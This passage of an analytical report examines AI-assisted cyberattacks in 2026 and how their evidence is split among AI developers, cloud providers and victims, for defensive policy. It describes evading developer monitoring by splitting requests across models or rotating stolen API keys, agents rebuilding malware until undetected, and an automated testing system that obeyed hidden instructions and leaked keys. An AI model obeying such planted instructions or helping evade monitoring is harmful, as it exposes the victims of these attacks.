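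Several other companies probably have unpublished evidence. The attacker connected the AI agent to Shodan, a search engine for devices exposed on the internet, and to VulDB, a database of software flaws. Both may have records of what the attacker looked up before each break-in. The company that rented out the American server presumably knows who paid for it.

The alleged victims confirmed very little. The electoral institute said it had not identified any breach in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied that the attacker had got into its systems. Gambit may have been wrong about some of the victims it listed. Others may not have noticed the attacker, or may have preferred not to admit the breach.

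The AI developers seem to have been late as well. Anthropic said it investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts, which suggests that it learned of the campaign from Gambit. OpenAI also banned accounts and thanked Gambit for getting in touch. If Anthropic did miss the campaign, the split of evidence between companies is a poor explanation, because the attacker sent Claude Code more than 1,000 prompts and Anthropic had most of the record in its own logs.

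In April 2026 Trend Micro found a second campaign, against Brazilian financial companies, that looked like the work of the same group. Both sets of attackers used the same open-source tools in the same way and had their own programs for tunnelling into a victim's network. But the newer scripts contained Portuguese, whereas the attacker in the Mexican campaign wrote in Spanish. Trend Micro therefore tracks the campaigns separately and considers their relationship unknown. Unrelated attackers may come to use similar methods if they give similar jobs to similar AI agents.

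Trend Micro also could not tell which AI service the attackers in Brazil had used. This makes it harder to combine evidence, because a victim in that position doesn't know which developer to ask.

### The FortiGate firewalls

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by CJ Moses, attributes the campaign to a Russian-speaking individual or small group who wanted money and had limited skills. The attacker got in through management pages that the owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords, and did not need a flaw in the firewalls themselves. From each device the attacker copied the configuration file, which contains passwords and details of the network behind it. The attacker used these to get into some of the networks and went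 after account databases and backup servers, as attackers often do before deploying ransomware.

Amazon found that the attacker had used at least two commercial AI providers, which it did not name. One was the main tool for writing programs and planning attacks, and the attacker used the other for help moving around inside a particular network. The attacker once submitted the complete layout of a victim's internal network, including addresses, machine names and working credentials, and asked for a plan to reach more systems. A developer that noticed this one request could probably have identified the victim and sent a warning.

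The blog Cyber and Ramen named the models. Cyber Security News reported that a misconfigured server had exposed software that built DeepSeek and Claude into the attacks. According to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues' (2026) summary of the blog's findings, DeepSeek did the comparatively simple reconnaissance, while Claude assessed vulnerabilities and ran attack tools. The division may have been less clear-cut, since the trade publication Assured (2026) describes a program named ARXON that sent data about victims' networks to both models and received step-by-step plans.

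Cyber Security News also gives a much larger number than Amazon, 2,500 devices in 106 countries. These appear to be the devices the attacker's software processed, whereas Amazon counted those the attacker got into.

Amazon's position as one of the largest cloud providers did not help it here, because it saw no sign that the attacker had used its cloud. During routine work, its threat intelligence team came across a server hosting malicious tools, where the attacker had also left unencrypted attack plans, victims' configurations and source code. DeepSeek and Anthropic presumably each had the requests sent to their own models. The firewalls' owners had records of somebody signing in with the right password. The attacker chose targets by weakness, not industry, so the victims were too scattered for any one national response team or industry sharing centre to have seen more than a fraction of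 them.

Amazon published two of the attacker's internet addresses and the dates they were used, so any FortiGate owner could search old logs for them. It warned that other indicators would be of limited use, because most of the attacker's tools were open-source programs that legitimate testers also run. It also sent indicators to "relevant partners" it did not name, so outsiders can't tell whether the two AI companies were included.

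### The argument that AI scatters the evidence

In May 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which had earlier published a memo on GTG-1002, released a report by Mittelsteadt and colleagues. It argues that Anthropic could track GTG-1002 because the attackers ran everything through one company's model, and that later attackers will probably avoid this mistake. Attackers can often split an attack into separate tasks and send them to different models. They can also spread their programs and servers across vendors and cloud platforms, and may eventually hijack other people's AI agents, which would further hide the source of the activity. If this continues, no single AI developer, platform or defender will have enough evidence to detect a campaign.

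Research has found that a single developer has more difficulty recognising misuse when the attacker divides it between models. Each developer can still catch misuse of its own models, but it may lack the context to see that a request is part of a larger operation. A developer that sees only a fraction of the work will also find it harder to describe the attacker's methods.

Attackers now routinely use several models. *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Paganini, 2026) describes a group that used both against government systems and financial firms. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* reports another case, in which an attacker broke into at least 14 companies with Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

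Unit 42 found a single operator with four AI tools that together could access models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers. The operator reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through a proxy service, which forwards users' requests to the developers. With such a service, a developer may see only the proxy's account, where an attacker's requests are mixed with other users' requests.

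But none of these cases shows an attacker dividing the work to hide it. In Mexico, the attacker went to ChatGPT when Claude got stuck, and the FortiGate attacker consulted a second model for much the same reason. Claude did most of the work against the 14 companies, and Codex had a small supporting role. So one developer usually had most of the evidence, even if it did not act on it. The argument is better read as a forecast of what attackers will do once they take more care, which seems plausible because using a second model is easy for an attacker.

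### Open-weight models

When an attacker divides work between AI models, each developer has a record of only part of it. The developer of an open-weight model may have no record at all, because an attacker who runs the model on his own machine sends nothing to the company that trained it. The company can't detect his suspicious requests, ban him or warn his victims. It can't withdraw the model either, because he already has the files.

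Pooling developers' records doesn't help when attackers run a model on a machine they control, because the developer has no log of that use. If the attacker rents the machine, the cloud provider can see that a customer is running heavy computation, but usually not what the model is doing. The prompts and answers exist only where the attacker keeps them.

An attacker can also use an open-weight model that another company runs, and that company then has a log. DeepSeek releases its models' files but also sells access to the models as a service. The operator that Unit 42 described used this service, and the FortiGate attacker probably did too, since Amazon refers to commercial providers. If so, DeepSeek would have logs of both attackers' use. Investigators in other countries can use those logs only if DeepSeek searches them and shares what it finds.

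*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on sources of evidence about attackers' use of AI, ranks AI developers' logs as the clearest and most detailed source. It predicts that attackers will leave hosted models if open-weight models become about as cost-effective, if safeguards on hosted models become too strict to work around, or if most attacks turn out not to need the best models. Attackers can also partly make up for using a weaker model by running it for longer.

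The first condition may be close to being met. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, scored higher than Claude 4.6 in April 2026 on CyberGym, a test of vulnerability analysis. The FortiGate campaign arguably met the third condition already, because it depended on weak passwords and well-known tools, but its attacker still used Claude. Hosted models are convenient, and an attacker with limited skills may not want to set up and maintain a large model, so attackers could move away from hosted models more slowly than the test scores suggest.

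### Why a divided campaign is hard to notice

Dividing the work can defeat a developer's alarm, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that five AI developers each have 10,000 honest security testers among their customers. Each tester sends an average of four suspicious-looking requests a week. The number varies from week to week according to the Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that happen independently at a steady rate. Each developer investigates any customer who sends 12 or more in a week. An honest tester has about a 0.09% chance of doing so, so each developer gets about nine false alarms a week, which a small team can handle.

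If an attacker sends 30 suspicious requests to one developer in a week, the alarm goes off. If the attacker instead sends six to each of five developers, each sees a customer who is slightly busier than average, and nobody investigates.

If the developers lowered the threshold to six requests a week, they would flag the attacker. But about 21% of honest testers send at least that many in an ordinary week, so each developer would also get about 2,150 false alarms, too many for any team to investigate.

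Alternatively, the developers could pool their records and add up each customer's requests across all five. This gives the full count of 30, but only if the attacker's five accounts share something, such as a payment card, an internet address or a victim's name in the prompts. Otherwise, the pool contains five apparently unrelated customers with six requests each. Pooling therefore helps only if the records can be matched, so the proposed Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange would need a way to match them.

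Even with perfect matching, honest testers complicate detection because they use several models too. If each tester has an account with only one developer, a threshold of 12 on the pooled totals produces about 46 false alarms a week across all five, and a total of 30 is far above what honest customers are likely to reach. But if the same 10,000 testers use all five developers and send an average of four suspicious requests a week to each, their pooled average is 20, and about 220 of them send 30 or more in any given week. The attacker is again hard to pick out, although 220 is much better than 2,150 at every developer.

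The calculation treats all suspicious requests as equal, but real developers can give more weight to the more revealing ones. The FortiGate attacker's request containing details of a victim's whole network and credentials was far more revealing than a dozen general questions about scanning. A developer that weighs the content of requests can sometimes detect a divided campaign from only the part it sees.

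### How much the scattering matters

Attackers were spreading their evidence across companies long before they used AI. They rent servers from several providers and send traffic through relay networks, and investigators can still connect many of the pieces. A second AI developer is another company with some of the records, but its logs are harder for outsiders to get. A security company can often look up a server or obtain a malicious file by itself, whereas nobody outside an AI developer can examine its logs without its help.

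Victims still see the intrusion, whichever models helped to plan it. The attacker has to sign in to the firewall, move through the network and copy the data, and each step can leave a trace. Trend Micro was tracking the attacker in Mexico from late 2025, before any public account of the use of Claude. Google has both logs from its Gemini models and forensic data from real break-ins, so it can combine the two kinds of evidence within one company.

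However, a victim can have the traces without recognising them. A sign-in with a correct password looks normal. Trend Micro also notes that the AI agents in the two campaigns it described wrote new scripts for each task, so security products that look for known tools were less likely to notice them. Investigators may also find fewer repeated mistakes in such scripts, like the misspelling in the freight case.

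Attackers' carelessness has been the most successful source of evidence in 2026. AI agents keep detailed records by default, and attackers have reasons to want them. The attacker in Mexico had the agent keep a folder of notes on each victim so it could pick up unfinished work later. In the case of the 14 companies, the attacker had installed both agents on the machine he worked from. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes how investigators recovered more than 1,000 sessions from that machine, including the prompts, the tools and the models' reasoning. The espionage group that used Claude Code and DeepSeek had left 2,431 files in an open directory, which researchers found by following a distinctive header in the servers' web traffic.

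When a campaign is divided between AI models, a find like this can be more useful than any one developer's logs, because the attacker's machine has the work of all the models in one place. Investigators don't have to match accounts between companies or ask permission to see the records.

But these discoveries are little guide to what careful attackers do, since the public mostly hears of the ones who left a server open. Check Point notes that researchers learned what had happened in Mexico only after they recovered material from servers the attacker controlled. An attacker who used the same models and encrypted the files might still be unknown, and there is no good way to estimate how many such attackers exist. The essay on visibility predicts that AI models will get better at hiding their operators' tracks, in which case open servers will become rarer.

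## Russian espionage and the ShinyHunters affiliates: evidence held by many companies

Investigators could follow most of each of the Mexican and FortiGate campaigns in files the attackers had left on open servers. In two other campaigns of 2026, the evidence was spread across more companies. In one, Russian spies reached their targets through hotel WiFi suppliers and Microsoft's email service. In the other, criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to publish it, used Amazon's servers, other people's AI accounts and a chain of software suppliers. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers both campaigns, under the labels GTG-20006 and GTG-50014.

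### The Russian campaign as Anthropic saw it

GTG-20006 used Claude at nearly every stage, so Anthropic had a record of the planning and of many attacks. The group's AI agents researched and registered web domains, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for signs that recipients had fallen for them. Anthropic counted more than 20 target organisations, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and defence companies. Most were in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with others in the Middle East and Asia.

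That count includes organisations that appear only in the group's plans, so CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) overstates the damage by reporting that the campaign "hit" more than 20. But the count is probably too low for targets, because the group scanned the email and remote access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

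The thefts left records in many places. The group copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components, whose email hosts should have logs of the exports. It took over WhatsApp accounts by linking its own software to them as an extra device, which WhatsApp could see. It also used stolen credentials to sign in to a government technology authority in North Africa and stole more than 300,000 national identity records. As with GTG-1002, Anthropic could connect these thefts because the group had used Claude for all of them.

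Two parts of the campaign ran through other companies' systems. The group broke into at least three companies that provide guest WiFi for hotels. It used administrators' stolen passwords to change the companies' DNS records, which translate a web address into the number of the server to contact. Guests who joined the WiFi then reached the group's servers, where some saw a page urging them to install malware.

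The group got into Microsoft 365 accounts mainly through device code phishing. A device without a proper keyboard, such as a meeting-room screen, can sign in to Microsoft by showing a short code, which the user types into a Microsoft page on a laptop. The group started a sign-in of this kind and persuaded the victim to type the code into the genuine Microsoft page. Microsoft then gave the group a login token, which proves that a user has already signed in. The group registered its own devices with the victim's organisation to keep its access. It took mail from at least eight organisations.

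### How Microsoft's account and Anthropic's came together

The security company ReliaQuest published first, on 23 July 2026. Its *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi*, by Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues, described attackers who had taken over WiFi gateways at hotels and conference centres to hijack the accounts of travelling employees. Microsoft followed with *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) on 31 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Midnight Blizzard Targets Travelers via Captive Portals*. The name refers to the captive portal, the login page that a guest sees before getting online. Microsoft had seen the hotel attacks since early May and dates the group's AI-assisted phishing to February. In September, Anthropic noted that Microsoft's post covered the method of theft and malware delivery that GTG-20006 had used.

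In its post, Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their collaboration during the investigation, so the companies had been in contact before it published. Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic says when the first contact took place, who approached whom or what was shared. Outsiders can establish only that the companies had put their accounts together by the end of July. OpenAI's role is also unclear. The group may have used OpenAI's models, or OpenAI may have searched its logs and found nothing.

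Even so, this was earlier than in a case from the previous year. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI disrupted an attacker and then recognised it in a later threat report from Anthropic. OpenAI seems to have made the match only after both companies had acted separately.

The published details support the link between CaptiveCrunch and GTG-20006. Anthropic lists a program called CloudSyncSvc among the group's malware, and Microsoft found a remote-control program that installs itself on Windows as "Cloud Sync Service". Both companies also describe malware that stops a victim's computer from receiving new malware signatures, and device code phishing in which the attackers then register their own devices. But Microsoft named the remote-control program CornFlake, and the program it calls ChocoShell may be the browser password stealer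 that Anthropic lists as PowerChrome. Without a list of equivalent names, a defender has to match the programs by comparing descriptions.

The accounts also show how a partial view can mislead. CyberInsider reports that ReliaQuest saw techniques associated with APT28, a Russian hacking group, but did not name a culprit. Microsoft noticed the same resemblance but attributed the attacks to a part of Midnight Blizzard, its name for APT29. The American and British governments attribute APT29, the group behind the SolarWinds intrusion, to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft based its conclusion partly on similarities to the group's earlier device code phishing, its way of extracting email and its choice of victims. Much of that evidence would be in sign-in and email records, which a hotel's WiFi gateway doesn't keep.

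The attacks' purpose also looked different in the two companies' evidence. ReliaQuest assessed that the attackers wanted corporate travellers' accounts. Anthropic's records showed the group combining guest information from hotel systems with data from guests' devices to target particular people, especially those connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers. A company that had read only ReliaQuest's report would have considered every employee with a hotel booking equally at risk.

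Anthropic also had evidence that probably explains how the group got into the WiFi networks, which Microsoft was still investigating in July. Microsoft had noticed that many of the networks used similar equipment and management systems, and suspected that the attackers had access to some shared service. ReliaQuest thought the attackers had probably got in through exposed management pages with weak or reused passwords. Anthropic found that the group had broken into at least three WiFi suppliers, which fits Microsoft's suspicion better than ReliaQuest's explanation. Either Anthropic learned this after July, or Microsoft knew and chose not to publish it, perhaps because the suppliers were still removing the intruders.

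Microsoft's and Anthropic's attributions should not be counted as independent evidence. Anthropic describes its attribution as "consistent with public reporting" that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, and that reporting presumably includes Microsoft's. Microsoft also had Anthropic's help. The two companies hold different records, so their agreement means more than that of two vendors copying the same feed, but an outsider can't tell how much each company's judgement relied on the other's.

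### Why shared indicators expire sooner

GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware. If any did, the agents changed the code, rebuilt the program and tested it again until no product flagged it. The group then moved the new version to disposable servers, from which victims would download it.

Suppose that an antivirus company first recognises a file at nine on Monday morning and blocks it for its own customers. By noon, the attackers have noticed and replaced the file. The company passes the file to a central platform on Wednesday, a two-day delay like the one Galloway and colleagues observed at one antivirus company. Everyone who receives the fingerprint then blocks a file that the attackers stopped using two days earlier. A feed that delivered the fingerprint within half an hour would protect its recipients until noon, but even instant sharing would give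 them at most three hours of protection from the old file.

These times are invented, because Anthropic does not report how often the agents checked or how long a rebuild took. It says attackers can now outpace detection "at least in theory", so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is uncertain.

Microsoft listed 12 indicators for CaptiveCrunch with the date each first appeared, and nine date from July, the month of publication. The two file fingerprints are from 3 and 10 July, while one server address goes back to 27 February. That fits Bianco's ranking, in which files are easier to replace than addresses. The evidence is limited, however, because the list is small and doesn't show when each item went out of use, and Microsoft may have left out older ones.

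However, the four web domains that CyberInsider names from ReliaQuest's report of 23 July are also on Microsoft's list, published eight days later. That list has nothing that first appeared after the 23rd. The group may have been slower to replace its domains than its malware, or Microsoft may not have found the replacements yet.

Attackers don't need AI for the simplest changes. Microsoft describes the group's control panel, which it calls FruitStone, where an operator building a new copy of CornFlake could tick a box to scramble names inside the program, which would normally change its fingerprint. The panel could also send a new list of server addresses to every infected computer, so a defender who blocked the old address might find the malware already using another. AI agents add the ability to rewrite the code that caused a particular detection, which used to take a programmer.

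An expired indicator can still help a company find an earlier intrusion if the company knows which dates to search in its logs. Amazon gave the dates of use for its FortiGate indicators, but Microsoft gave only the date when each of its indicators first appeared.

To block new attacks, defenders need traces that stay the same when attackers rebuild their malware. They can find every version of CornFlake that poses as "Cloud Sync Service" by searching for that name, much as the misspelled browser name exposed the attackers in the freight case. Microsoft also published a search for new program files that appear on a computer within two minutes of its joining a WiFi network with a login page, and warned that some results would be harmless.

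GTG-20006 used Claude to modify malware that security products had flagged, so Anthropic's logs could contain parts of the new code before anyone else sees it, including victims. Anthropic would not necessarily have the fingerprint, which depends on the finished file, but it could describe features of the code that an antivirus company might look for. It could do this only while the attackers use a hosted model.

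Other observers report the same trend. In a forecast to 2027, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected skilled attackers to experiment with automating rapid changes to malware and servers, which would make their activity harder to identify and track. By November 2026, analysts were telling CyberScoop that attackers increasingly build new malware for each target, which makes it harder to recognise a group by its tools.

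### The ShinyHunters affiliates

Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several clusters of criminals who used Claude to steal data and extort money, and who it suspects are ShinyHunters affiliates. The clusters had their own tools and working habits, but Anthropic judged that they belonged to one operation because they shared an approach and an aim, from harvesting credentials to demanding a ransom. That is weaker evidence than shared code or servers, though Anthropic may have more than it has published.

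One French-speaking operator, who used the name "frkoo" among others, rented ten virtual machines from Amazon Web Services. The operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps from several app stores and searched each for credentials that its programmers had left inside by mistake. Working credentials went straight to a group on the messaging service Telegram that the operator had divided into more than 100 categories by source. A separate program collected access tokens for GitHub, where programmers store their code. Most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic associates with frkoo began with these credentials or tokens.

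Unlike in the FortiGate campaign, Amazon hosted the attacker's machines here, so it should have records of the account that rented them. Anthropic doesn't say whose account that was. If frkoo used stolen cloud credentials to rent the machines, Amazon's records would lead to another victim.

Another affiliate broke into a company that sells software as an online service and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. It also copied the store of login sessions, which held more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for Microsoft's identity service, belonging to more than 40 organisations. This took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. An organisation might not notice that its tokens had been stolen, because nobody had touched its own network.

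During several intrusions, the criminals also found API keys for AI services. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request so that the AI developer knows which customer to bill. The criminals took their targets' keys from the targets' software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, breaking into a French retail chain, probing an identity platform for blockchain applications and continuing an earlier attack on a non-profit. Frkoo also worked on a shop for stolen payment cards whose web address imitated that of the French police.

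The table lists the companies that probably held part of the evidence. Anthropic describes only its own findings, so the other rows are inferences from the records such companies usually keep.

| Holder | What it could have noticed | Why it might have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the stolen AI key | A larger bill, requests at odd hours, projects that its staff did not recognise | The thieves took the key from a supplier, so the owner's own systems showed no break-in |
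| Anthropic (AI developer) | Attacks on several unrelated organisations under one key | The account belonged to a real customer who also sent ordinary requests |
| Amazon | Ten machines downloading apps in bulk and running a tool that looks for credentials | Security researchers do the same, and a cloud provider does not normally inspect what its customers' machines are doing |
| Microsoft | Tokens from more than 40 organisations in use at the same few addresses | The tokens were genuine, and those that the thieves never used would leave no trace with Microsoft |
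| Software vendor | Someone reading the data of 200 customers in quick succession and copying the session store | The vendor's own maintenance work can also touch many customers |
| Telegram | Bots posting credentials to a group day and night | It had no record of where the credentials came from, and may not look inside a private group without a complaint |
| Victims | Bulk downloads, new administrator accounts, a ransom demand | Customers of the software vendor lost data that was stored on somebody else's systems |

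Two of these records would often have been enough to connect victims who did not know about each other. If the software vendor had sent Microsoft a list of the stolen tokens, Microsoft could have cancelled them and checked whether the thieves had already used any. If a victim had given Amazon one address, Amazon could have found the other machines rented by the same customer. The operators' carelessness made this easier. Frkoo exposed the address of one of the Amazon machines, along with several tokens that control Telegram bots.

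The speed of the thefts limits what such an exchange could prevent. In another breach, a thief went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, which leaves little time to warn anyone. But a warning can help even a week after login tokens are stolen, because some may still work and the victim can cancel them.

Anthropic says it banned the accounts and worked with authorities, industry partners and victims. It published addresses, Telegram group identifiers and where the thieves sent data. It did not name the software vendors, so a company that uses dozens of online services can't tell from the report whether to ask any of them about a breach. The vendors may have told their customers privately. Anthropic also cites no outside account of these thefts comparable to Microsoft's post on CaptiveCrunch.

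### When the customer on record is a victim

An attacker who opens an account with an AI developer may give a false name and payment details, but the account is still the attacker's. If the attacker uses a stolen key instead, the requests go through an innocent company's account. The developer's log accurately records the requests, the times and the key, but it links the activity to that company. According to Anthropic, stolen keys give criminals "loot", "compute" and "cover", because they can sell the keys, run their attacks at somebody else's expense, and leave the activity in the owner's name.

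In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50029 attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, working for a month entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist had written a program that searched publicly available software packages for exposed keys and tested them. It then rotated requests among the working keys to hide the attack traffic among the owners' own requests. Rotation also leaves each account with only a share of the suspicious requests, as dividing the work among several AI developers does. With rotation, though, the accounts are all in one developer's logs, so that developer can compare them.

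To find such an attacker, a developer has to ignore the account name and look for what the intruder's requests have in common. A logistics company that normally uses its key to answer customers' questions in Polish has no reason to ask in French for help with a website flaw. The key may also be in use in two places at once, or an internet address that used it yesterday may be using another company's key today. Anthropic published the addresses GTG-50029 worked from, which are more useful to other developers than the account names.

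Mistaking the owner of a stolen key for the attacker can harm the owner twice. Banning the account cuts off a service the owner may depend on, while the thief moves to the next key. If the developer also sends the account name to other companies as an indicator of compromise, they may treat the owner as an attacker. The log mixes the owner's prompts with the thief's, and the developer would have to separate them before sharing anything. The developer can ask the owner whether the key was stolen, but an attacker caught using his own account might also claim that it was.

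The owner of stolen keys can help more than any of the AI providers. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, who hid instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system would process. The system followed them and disclosed the company's keys for several AI providers. The criminal switched to these keys and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. Each provider could see only the requests sent to its own models. The company that owned the keys was a customer of all the providers, so it could ask each for its own account's records and combine them, without any provider having to show another its logs.

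### Resold access

Many criminals buy access from a reseller instead of stealing keys themselves. The reseller passes their requests to an AI developer through his own accounts. Fraudulent resellers get some of their accounts from thieves, and replace accounts that run out or that the owners cancel. As with the proxy service in the case Unit 42 described, only the reseller could say which buyer sent which request, and someone who sells stolen access is unlikely to keep good records or respond to police requests.

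Buyers can't always tell which model they are using either. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also installed a program that stole their Anthropic credentials, which it sold to other resellers. Investigators who seized a buyer's computer might find months of apparent conversations with Claude that Anthropic had no record of. The opposite can happen too. Anthropic says that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, a practice it links to networks of fraudulent accounts used to copy its models. An investigator who knows which service an attacker paid for may therefore still ask the wrong company for the log.

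The NCSC raised the problem of resold access on 24 November 2026, in a post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. The attackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs intended for security testing that let AI agents run a whole attack. According to CyberScoop, the officials attributed the speed, persistence and low cost of the attacks to these frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

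AI resellers are much better for investigators than open models that attackers run themselves. When attackers use a reseller, the developer still has a full record, though under the wrong name, and can find the victims in the prompts and warn them. Press accounts of the NCSC's post don't say how many attackers used each source, so it is hard to know how much evidence developers can still reach. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that month that older, easily available models such as DeepSeek's had worked well enough for many attackers. In one attack on a health care organisation in Argentina, an agent with only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a flaw in 90 minutes.

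The victims may be better placed than the AI developers to detect these attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found the frameworks noisy, and so easy to detect, because they try everything in quick succession. The NCSC identified Artex as the most prominent and named five others, including PentAGI, which GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 had used. Because unrelated attackers download the same frameworks, a victim can learn from the noise that an attack is under way but very little about who is behind it. The NCSC also warned that future frameworks might be quieter.

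## The Frontier Model Forum: sharing among AI developers

Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the hotel WiFi attacks, but none of the three has explained how they exchanged evidence. All three belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which the largest American AI developers have agreed to share some kinds of security information. How much of a scattered campaign they could piece together through the forum depends on who belongs and what they have agreed to share.

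### Members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. It writes guidance on managing severe risks from the most capable AI models, funds research and helps its members exchange information. Its budget is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

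To join, a company must show that it can "develop or deploy at scale" frontier models, the most advanced ones. It also needs a record of safety work and a clear intention to contribute. Chris Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, still listed six members in *The AI Security Landscape*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June.

### What the agreement covers

All the members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* names three categories:

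- Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as prompts that get past its safeguards.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. Members can share suspected attackers, their methods and cyber-threat indicators.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons.

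The definition of threats covers attacks on AI models, but the attackers in the campaigns described so far mostly used AI models to attack others. GTG-1002 partly fits the definition. The group manipulated Claude by claiming to do defensive testing, so Anthropic could have shared that trick under the agreement, and probably the group's internet addresses. But the name of a back-door account in a victim's database doesn't clearly fit any of the categories. The Forum may interpret them broadly, since it also says the agreement is meant to help manage advanced cyber threats. Anthropic did share information about GTG-1002 with other frontier laboratories, but it isn't clear whether it did so through the Forum.

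Only members receive the information. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announced plans to try sharing with outsiders, starting with other frontier AI companies. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published that May, still described this as future work, along with sharing with governments. Many developers have their own voluntary channels to the American government, according to Meserole, but victims and national response teams get nothing directly from the Forum's agreement.

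Competition law is one reason for the narrow scope. The members compete for the same customers, and the law can restrict rivals from exchanging commercial information or agreeing on whom to serve. If Anthropic told OpenAI which customers had sent it millions of requests, the warning would also give OpenAI a useful list of large buyers. If both companies then agreed to close a customer's accounts, the customer might complain of a boycott.

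The Forum therefore limits what members share and what they may do with it. Its brief in May listed nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security, including threat detection, incident response and research. A company could use a rival's warning to look for abuse of its own models, but not to win the rival's customers. Meserole told Congress that industry needed clear guidance on what it could share under antitrust and export control law, which suggests that the existing legal protection for sharing leaves companies in some doubt.

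The Forum says members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this has led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It hasn't said how many items they shared or given an example of an attack that this sharing prevented. Galloway and colleagues could measure sharing among antivirus vendors by sending them a test file, but outsiders have no similar way to measure sharing within the Forum.

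Companies could also use their frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will manage severe risks from their own models, to commit to sharing threat intelligence. The Forum has done much to promote these frameworks, but none of the technical reports on them that it lists in its annual report is devoted to sharing evidence of attacks. Those reports cover capability assessments, risk thresholds, mitigations and outside assessments.

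### Copying models through networks of accounts

The best-documented test of sharing among AI developers so far has been the copying of their models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. But a competitor can also open thousands of accounts under false names, send millions of questions and train its own model on the replies.

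Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of such attacks, alleging that together they had exchanged more than 16 million prompts and answers with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September threat report described campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave far larger numbers.

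| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
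| SenseTime | None | No figure |

The figures are a poor guide to how fast the copying grew, because they cover different periods and Anthropic may have got better at finding such accounts. Also, not every exchange produced an answer for a model to learn from. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and Moonshot's activity included relaying its own customers' requests to Claude.

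An account in one of these networks can look ordinary. At its peak, the operation that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 requests per account each day, which a programmer running AI agents all day might reach. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt is harmless by itself, but not when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

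In February, Anthropic linked the accounts by comparing their internet addresses, the servers behind their traffic, and their request metadata (the technical details that accompany a prompt). DeepSeek's accounts were synchronized and shared payment methods. Anthropic traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with MiniMax's public product plans. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

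Alibaba's operators added the same prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. A habit like that could link accounts that share no address or payment card, as the misspelled browser name linked the freight cases. But Anthropic hasn't explained which evidence it relied on here.

Other links, such as a shared pool of accounts, are weaker evidence than they seem. Alibaba got most of its access through two pools, and when Anthropic banned the first, of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic soon moved to the second. Some of these accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same proxy services sell to several companies. Two requests from one pool may therefore come from unrelated customers, as with a relay network. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to named companies "with high confidence", but outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

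### What rivals told one another

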